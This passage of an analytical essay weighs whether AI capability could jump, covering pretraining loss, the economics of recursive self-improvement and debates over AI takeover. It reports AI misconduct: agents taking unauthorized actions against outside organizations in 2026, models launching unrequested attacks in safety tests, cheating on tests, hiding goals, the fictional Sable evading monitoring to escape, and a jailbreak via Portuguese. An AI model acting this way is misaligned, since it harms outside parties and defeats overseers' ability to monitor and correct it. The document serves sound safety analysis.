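Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of the progress came from each stage of training. Then Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining loss must explain the difference. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan compared using Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index.

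| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o's pretrained network much more reinforcement learning. This added 15.5 points, about a year's progress at the usual rate, without any improvement in prediction. On a set of doctorate-level science questions, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing, while o1 got more than 70% right. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved, scoring 130, 133 and 140, though their losses were nearly equal.

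GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closest to a test of size in this period. OpenAI called it its largest model so far and didn't give it the reasoning training that o1 had received. It scored ten points above GPT-4o. Greater size still helped, but less than reasoning did, and it produced no sharp change. OpenAI then relied less on size. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was clearly the better model.

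GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, thinking time, tools and data, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their abilities comes from size. Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare humans with chimpanzees. Only the early models come close to differing in scale alone, so only they can be used to isolate its effect.

### The fall in prediction error in 2026

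Pretraining has recently started to matter more again. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

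GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. According to Pachocki, that model began to produce groundbreaking results, and answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

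Models gained seven percentage points in next-token prediction and, by the end of that gain, had begun to solve open mathematical problems. This looks very much like a difference in amount becoming a difference in kind, but some of it has more ordinary explanations. Every step of a proof has to work, so a small gain in reliability may be enough to produce a steep rise in success. Mowshowitz also points out that everything about the models was improving at once, so the lower prediction loss may not have caused the mathematical progress.

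The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own computer code, so a model trained on more code could score better without being better in general. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it isn't clear that the figures are adjusted for this. Each company uses its own data, so only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

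Even a real fall in loss may not come from larger models, because better data and algorithms also lower loss. Raschka wants to see the same graph plotted against training compute. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly automated AI research. The pseudonymous writer gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. A backlog like that would produce a steep fall that soon levels off. This seems the best explanation to start from, and the losses of the next few models should show whether it is enough.

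Another result is hard to attribute to longer thinking or tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and estimated its 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of the range was more than a year ahead of the forecast, so the result counts as a discontinuity in the forecasters' sense. However, the estimate is rough because Astra scored near the top of the test, and reinforcement learning may have helped here too.

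No one can explain why abilities appear at one loss and not another. Branwen asked in 2020 how anybody could predict which abilities would emerge when, and when OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would give the correct next token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

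Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, 机器之心 reports. That is under five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, so the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to those models was less than one of Davidson's chimpanzee-to-human steps. Yet METR's time horizon grew 180-fold, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It had grown about 120-fold over the four steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

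The comparison mixes two companies and an unofficial estimate, and it counts operations without allowing for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. But these problems are too small to explain the gap. Enlarging networks gave them new abilities up to GPT-4, and step 4 of the worm argument is no stronger a claim than that. Since then, developers have found larger gains elsewhere. The record therefore gives little reason to expect that the next great change will come from a bigger network in particular, or that limiting size will ensure safety. A limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, even though o3 was more capable.

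## Could AI that speeds up AI research turn steady progress into a jump?

If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement can speed up the next. This could create a threshold that doesn't depend on artificial networks resembling brains. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This feedback would be the self-feeding process missing from the comparison with Fermi's pile, and the companies that build AI can measure it.

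People usually call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) says some writers use the term for any feedback from one model to the next, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may still be harder than the last.

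### The simplest model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose A = R^r, where R is the total research done so far and r is the returns to research. Doubling R then doubles A if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Now suppose AI running on those same chips does all the research. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the AI does it twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

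| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Like k in a chain reaction, r has a critical value of 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 9.2 years, though real software would reach some physical limit first. Even above the critical value, the speed-up starts small. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes a little under 11, a difference that would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

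Progress could still jump if r is below 1. Suppose software has been doubling once a year, and AI then takes over and immediately does ten times as much research as people did. At r = 0.8, progress starts slowing at once but takes about 13 doublings to return to its old pace. Those doublings take four and a half years instead of 13, and leave software about 8,000 times as good. People living through this would probably call it a jump, even though economists would say that the process fizzles out.

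### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet measure r for AI that does its own research, so economists have estimated it from older software written by people. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers test proposed changes and estimate how many rating points each update adds. Epoch converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, but the standard error leaves roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

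Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of program that solve mathematical problems. Its median estimate was above 1 in all four, but these estimates are much weaker because Epoch had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers in each field. For the whole US economy, its median was about 0.25, which means each doubling would take eight times as long as the last. Software research seems to have unusually high returns, which is why people take the possibility of a software explosion seriously.

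In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central guess of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time. One reader worried that the formal presentation would make these estimates look better founded than they are. He pointed out that half the inputs to one of them were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

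Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data have other problems. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision research. A count of papers about language therefore misses some of the research that improved language models. If the missing research grew more slowly than the rest, r is higher than estimated. The formula also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

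### Experiments need chips

That wait is the most serious omission from the simple model. To test an idea for a better network, a researcher usually has to train one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other training that never went directly into a product. If AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as many researchers, they would have to share the same chips.

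Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input at a company such as OpenAI, and human labour for the other third. In the standard formula for combining them, research effort equals labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3), so a thousandfold increase in researchers with the same chips produces only a tenfold increase in research. This cuts the returns that matter for an explosion to a third, so all of their estimates of those returns fall below 1. Their figures for OpenAI imply that each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last, so a tenfold speed-up would be gone after five doublings.

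Other formulas put a hard limit on research effort. Suppose labour L and compute K have equal weight and research effort is (½L^(−s) + ½K^(−s))^(−1/s), where a larger s makes it harder to replace one with the other. As L grows without limit while K stays fixed, the L term approaches zero, and research effort can never exceed 2^(1/s) times its starting level. The limit is twofold if s is 1, fourfold if s is 0.5 and 32-fold if s is 0.2. Davidson uses the last value as an illustration in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of s. A 30-fold limit would still allow a decade of progress in four months, whereas a twofold limit would give forecasters little reason to worry.

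AIs doing research might need less computing power than human researchers do, because they could choose their experiments better, stop the bad ones early and test more ideas on small networks. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and check. If so, small experiments would miss the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues mention a possible reply, that developers may have found improvements suited to large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of improvements.

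The loop also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the model a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it allows. If developers need three months to train a new model, test it and put it to work, they can complete at most four cycles a year, no matter how clever the models are. Improvements to the software around a model can be ready much sooner.

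AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's computing needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and then progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others.

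### Why the last tasks matter most

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but nearly all of these are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees went from pasting short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. The average capability of the best models has not risen anywhere near eight times as fast. Either much of the extra code isn't very useful, or writing code was never the main thing holding research back.

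In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast at 26%, but twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The share could therefore rise steadily while nearly all of the acceleration came at the end. This is the clearest way for steady progress to become a jump, but AI has to be able to take over the last few tasks. If people must still do 10% of the work, or if waiting for chips takes up 10% of the time, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

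Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, about what one would expect at 26%. Claude led less than 1% of the research even in February, so the research it led can't explain the rough doubling that METR estimated from late 2025. Claude's help with research led by people might explain it.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and they had to step in during more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents there rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when employees got access to the model that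 became GPT-6 Astra. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure what goes into the research. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but their output need not have grown as fast as their spending.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the writer Ramez Naam, made a similar complaint that month. In his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat even though its models do better on other tests. This is a fair reason to distrust figures for code and spending, but it is weaker as a forecast, since scores on a hard test can stay flat for a long time before they climb.

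METR has run an independent test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version. The full $10,000 would have paid for about four percentage points of human progress, but the models made only small contributions.

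*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent like this to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but that doesn't show it can reach the high ones. The first weeks of automated research might therefore look far more impressive than the months that follow. A better model is like a taller robot, so the important question is how much more fruit it can reach with each increase in height.

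### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

The first is the returns to research, which they put at about 1. The efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power for experiments. The second is how much capability a model gains from better methods. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

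They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. When Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, the index had risen 16 points, and engineers surveyed at Anthropic said Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. For the figure to be 15%, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

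The engineers' answer is self-reported and, as Cunningham and colleagues say, very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Gains in engineers' productivity also overstate the gain to research as a whole, because research needs chips as well as people. All of this suggests the loop was still well short of the threshold.

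The threshold is less certain. One estimate, which they list but don't use in the calculation, includes every stage of training and has efficiency growing tenfold a year. With staff and chips still tripling, the returns to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15% a point to 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed it. Their conclusion that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration is the best available reading of poor data, but this plausible change to a single input would reverse it.

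They also believe that the loops are getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a much larger effect from the latest few. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. That figure is also self-reported, but it concerns the choice of what to try next, one of the tasks people have expected to keep longest.

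A loop that did cross the threshold might still improve only some abilities. An AI system can make training cheaper by trying thousands of changes and keeping those that work, because a computer can check each result. The same approach suits mathematics and programming, but it is less suited to running a hospital or judging which scientific questions are worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near future, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow abilities than in everything AI does. Narrow acceleration could still lead to broader acceleration, since a system trying only to raise a test score could discover a way for models to keep learning after training.

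### Forecasts

The available forecasts are about different outcomes. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts both chips and better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong track record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In September 2026 Clark was one of more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI carrying out, by mid-2028, research projects that take people months.

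Clark's forecast could come true without the threefold acceleration. A system might build its successor with no human help but take as long as a human team would, because both have to wait for the same chips. The first group of forecasters also answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed, so their percentages would probably be higher now.

A randomized trial would be more useful than further forecasts. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the previous model, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for an experiment like this. If it showed that the gain per point was close to the threshold and rising, the company would have a warning before any acceleration appeared in its models' capabilities.

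## Does the risk of an AI takeover depend on a sudden jump?

A company that saw an acceleration coming would gain some time, but people who fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, disagree about how much that time would help. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover if anybody uses present methods to build AI far beyond human ability, however slowly it arrives. Clara Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of their book, that without a sudden jump in capability they can't justify their certainty or their claim that humanity gets only one attempt.

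### An argument that leaves out speed

The argument Yudkowsky and Soares make has roughly five steps.

1. Companies will keep improving AI until it is better than humanity at predicting and steering events.
2. Developers can't reliably choose the goals of such a system, because they grow it by adjusting billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.
3. Whatever its goals are, the system could pursue most of them better with more resources and with no humans able to switch it off.
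4. While AI is too weak to take over, people survive its failures and can learn from them. Once it is strong enough, a serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it.
5. So safety methods have to work on the first system that could take over, and present methods won't.

None of these steps depends on how quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find steady exponential growth reassuring. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare it to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony is invisible for the first day or two, then covers the dish within hours. If it covers 1% of the dish at noon, it fills the dish before 7 p.m.

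In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the alignment researcher Max Harms defends the fourth step by imagining an asteroid that astronomers discover so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers have learned a great deal from launching many spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone, even if the asteroid were just like others they had studied.

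Collier mainly objects to the fifth step. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, developers will have practised on systems only slightly weaker than the first one that could take over. That practice would be useless only if that first system were radically different from its predecessors, and she complains that the book hardly argues for this. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff, but she wasn't persuaded.

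She narrowed her claim in a reply to Harms, conceding that she had exaggerated the role of an intelligence explosion and calling the case for doom "maybe plausible" without a sudden jump. She also agreed that building superhuman AI carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but still rejected the claim that no current plan can work. The two sides are therefore closer than the reviews suggest, and both would presumably think a 20% chance of extinction intolerable.

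People sometimes succeed at things they can attempt only once. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself where no crew could repair it, and the failure of any one of more than 300 parts could have ended the mission, but it worked. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the ones that worked. They could answer that NASA's engineers understood every part of the telescope, and that it would not behave differently because it was being tested. This is a good answer, but it depends on how little we understand AI, and people might understand it better if they had more time.

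Harms is right that there can be a single decisive attempt without a sudden jump in capability, and Collier is right that this doesn't make failure certain. To conclude that failure is certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason why lessons from weaker systems won't carry over.

### The night in the story

Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable. Its developers run it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve hard math problems. During the night, Sable starts reasoning in a way the company can't monitor and plans its escape.

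Collier thinks this story relies on the kind of discontinuity that the argument supposedly doesn't need. Another reader replied that Sable has the same general abilities as before, with more computing power and a few design improvements of the usual size for a new generation. The story also mentions that AI models had produced thoughts about avoiding retraining as early as 2024.

Both descriptions fit the story. Sable gains no new kind of ability, but the consequences change suddenly, because its chance of escaping goes from negligible to high in one night. Capability rises and monitoring fails on the same night, so we can't learn from the story what would happen if the developers had a year between the two. Barak doubts that any safety technique would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run.

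### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to take over. He suspects they are assuming a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. If he is right, their case depends on the worm argument on this point.

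But an AI's behavior could also change sharply because its situation changed, without a leap in its abilities. A system that would lose a conflict with its developers has nothing to gain by starting one, so it would behave well whether or not it shared their goals. Once it could win, the same goals might lead it to behave very differently. A reader of Barak's post quoted the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares describe this difficulty as making alignment carry over from "Before" to "After". They compare it to testing a colleague called Bob as a town's mock dictator before giving him real power.

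Barak answers that there would be many Bobs. The first would do an intern's work, and later ones would manage teams, then run a real town and perhaps a province. To fool everyone, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He claims only that if this series ends badly, humanity will have had "many shots and missed them all".

Safety training has already failed in smaller ways to carry over to new situations, without a jump in capability. Companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around this. The failure supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the developers hadn't foreseen a fairly obvious gap, but it also supports Barak, because people found the gap while its consequences were survivable.

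Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI would change their minds. One said it would help to see failure rates close to zero on problems that developers already say they can control, such as models deleting whole codebases or lying in their written reasoning. This seems a fair test of gradualism, because if developers can learn from each generation of models, these rates should fall even as models become more capable.

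### Can a slow takeoff come without warning?

Suppose every generation of models has hidden goals, and each has a 30% chance of revealing them. If there are only two generations before one can take over, the chance that nobody gets any warning is 49%. With ten generations, it is about 3%. The main reason to prefer gradual progress is that it makes a warning more likely, even if each generation is quite good at hiding its goals.

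The calculation assumes that the 30% doesn't fall as models improve. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's post described a case in which it would. Suppose models above some level of capability can reliably hide their goals, but only models far above that level can take over. Developers could then study goals only in models too weak to hide them, and those models might differ from the dangerous ones in other important ways. The generations in between would give developers more time but no further warning, because those models could hide their goals too.

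That case requires the models to wait until they are likely to succeed. A system with a 10% chance of taking over might try if it expected to be replaced by a more capable successor with different goals. When companies release models every few weeks, a misaligned system has little reason to wait, unless it treats its successors as allies. If it tried and failed, people would have a very clear warning.

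Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume a sudden jump. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they argue that AI could get out of control quietly inside a laboratory once it can automate AI research. They describe humanity as running towards a cliff in the dark and fog. A sudden jump would make it easier for a takeover to happen without warning, but successful concealment could also allow this during a slow takeoff.

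### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares gave a more specific reason to expect old safety methods to fail, which he called the sharp left turn. He argued that an AI system's abilities would extend to new situations better than its good behaviour would. False beliefs get corrected when they lead to failures, such as a bridge falling down because it was built on bad physics, but bad goals don't get corrected in the same way. A system could therefore become good at many new tasks and still have the wrong goals. The usual example is that natural selection favoured people who had many children, but their descendants used their intelligence to invent contraception.

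Pope replied that we can learn little about AI from this comparison. Human culture changed far too quickly for natural selection to correct it, whereas developers can adjust the parameters that produce a model's behaviour as soon as they see a problem. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and set clever tests.

Pope and Kraus are right that developers have far more control than evolution did. But this doesn't refute Soares's point about beliefs and goals, which would apply even if humans had never evolved. Developers can correct only the behaviour they see and recognize as bad.

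In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes answers an optimist who was reassured that no sharp left turn had happened yet. Byrnes thinks the danger comes from combining the abilities to generate new ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without limit. Science does all three, but he argued that the public AI models of the time did not, to any significant degree. If so, their good behaviour was weak evidence about later systems. Since then, agents that try thousands of changes to a program and keep the ones that work have begun to do all three in a narrow way.

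Despite its name, the sharp left turn doesn't have to be quick. If an AI's abilities do extend further than its good behaviour, the gap between them could widen over several years. A slow turn would be easier to notice, but developers could notice it and still not know how to fix it.

### Capability and power

Collier calls taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning it depends on the defenders as well as the AI. She doesn't believe there is an IQ at which a system becomes able to do it. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI beats human experts but can't overpower everyone else, and thinks what happens in that range will depend on how people respond. The biologists she consulted were very sceptical that an AI, however intelligent, could design a new organism without a long series of real experiments.

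In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. A system might be able to run a power station without having access to one. They therefore want society to focus on limiting the power AI systems get, for example by restricting their permissions, monitoring them and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

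On this view, a jump in capability need not produce a jump in power, because a brilliant system with few permissions would still have to gain more permissions. But power can also jump while capability rises smoothly. If a government connected the same AI model to every power station in a single week, the model would gain enormous power without any improvement in its abilities.

Companies also have a strong reason to give AI agents power, since an agent that can't do anything isn't worth much. Barak expects a variety of AI models to become deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure. Although he expects continuous progress, he accepts that if these models all suddenly acted maliciously at that point, they could cause almost any amount of damage, possibly including human extinction. So a takeover is possible without any jump in capability if AI is integrated enough and alignment fails.

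It is harder to say how likely that is. If progress is gradual, defenders can use AI too, so an attacker may never get far enough ahead. A sudden jump in one laboratory would give one system a lead over everyone else, and in a long contest even a modest lead can decide the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the defenders' AI systems might cooperate with the attacker instead. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent cooperation on that scale. So a sudden jump makes a takeover more likely, but the difficulty of alignment probably matters more.

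### What counts as slow

The terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" have caused much confusion. AI Impacts gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

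World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. In Christiano's slow takeoff, it would double in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Bostrom might well call this takeoff moderate. Christiano expects it because he thinks weaker AI that could raise output by, say, half will come years before AI that could double it in a year.

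His definition measures the consequences of AI, and *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that these can change abruptly even if AI improves steadily. Suppose AI produces a tiny share of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples in size every year, the economy completes a four-year doubling about two months before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast. The AI part grows at a steady rate in both cases. An AI takeover could also come before either doubling, since a system doesn't need to raise output to seize control.

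*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but too steep to ski safely. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human work to all of it in about three years, and becomes much better than humans within another year.

METR's time horizons allow a similar calculation for the near future. In spring 2026 the best models reached a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away (16 × 2^3.4 ≈ 167).

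| Doubling time | From 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | about 10 months |
| 4 months (later estimates) | about 13 and a half months |
| 196 days (METR's estimate since 2019) | about 22 months |

In the first two rows, AI would go from two-day tasks to month-long ones in about a year without departing from the trend. That isn't much time for a government to write a law or for researchers to test a new safety method.

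All the inputs are uncertain. The best models may already have been able to do tasks longer than 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably. METR has also corrected an error that had raised recent scores by up to about a fifth, so the 89-day doubling time may be too short. The answer also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 could do only about an hour's work with 80% success, and going from there to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at four months each. No one knows whether month-long tasks are an important threshold for a takeover.

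### Byrnes's sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects AI that runs the cortex's still undiscovered algorithm to bring a jump that no one could predict from these trends. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of research will take it far beyond human ability. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025, puts the equivalent figure for today's approach in the millions of person-years.

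He thinks the change would take two years at most and might even happen during a single training run. It wouldn't require AI to improve itself. He also thinks such a system could learn on something like one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could build one, almost anywhere.

Someone who shares Christiano's view could object that researchers would get partial versions working first and compensate for their weaknesses by running them faster or copying them, which would spread progress over a longer period. Byrnes answers that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck were slow to clear, and he can't think of one. For language models, one obvious bottleneck is the shortage of chips for experiments. He rules it out only by assuming that the new algorithm needs very little computing power, which nobody can check until somebody finds the algorithm.

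If Byrnes is right, many safety lessons from language models wouldn't transfer, and inspecting large data centres wouldn't help much either. But none of this is a reason to expect the same jump from a larger language model.

### The warnings of 2026

Collier, Harms and Barak had their dispute in 2025. Between April and September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions involving outside organizations, as both companies later disclosed.

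The companies responded by pausing some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

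This looks a lot like the gradual warning that Barak predicted. The failures were serious, but people survived them, and developers changed their plans. Smaller signs had appeared for years, such as models that cheated on programming tests. Outsiders could also measure the tendency in simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an attack nobody had requested in 6.3% of runs, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, The Next Web reported in September. The institute tested Astra before its release with some safeguards switched off, so the public version may behave better. Still, people can see a rate rising from one model to the next long before it reaches 100%.

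Other details are less comforting, because they fit a change in kind that people noticed late. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably caused the July incident, and by then the victim had already made it public. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that some of its cases dated back to April. Models had been getting better at this sort of work for years, but an AI developer's own agents harming another organization was a new consequence. The developers hadn't been able to tell from a smooth capability curve when to expect it.

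The fairest description seems to be a gradual warning that was noticed late. It counts against the idea that AI would show no sign of trouble before a takeover. It is much weaker evidence that the signs would continue up to the takeover, because nobody can count the unauthorized actions that went undetected. METR also concluded that the agents in July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, so the incident is little evidence of how a system seeking control would behave.

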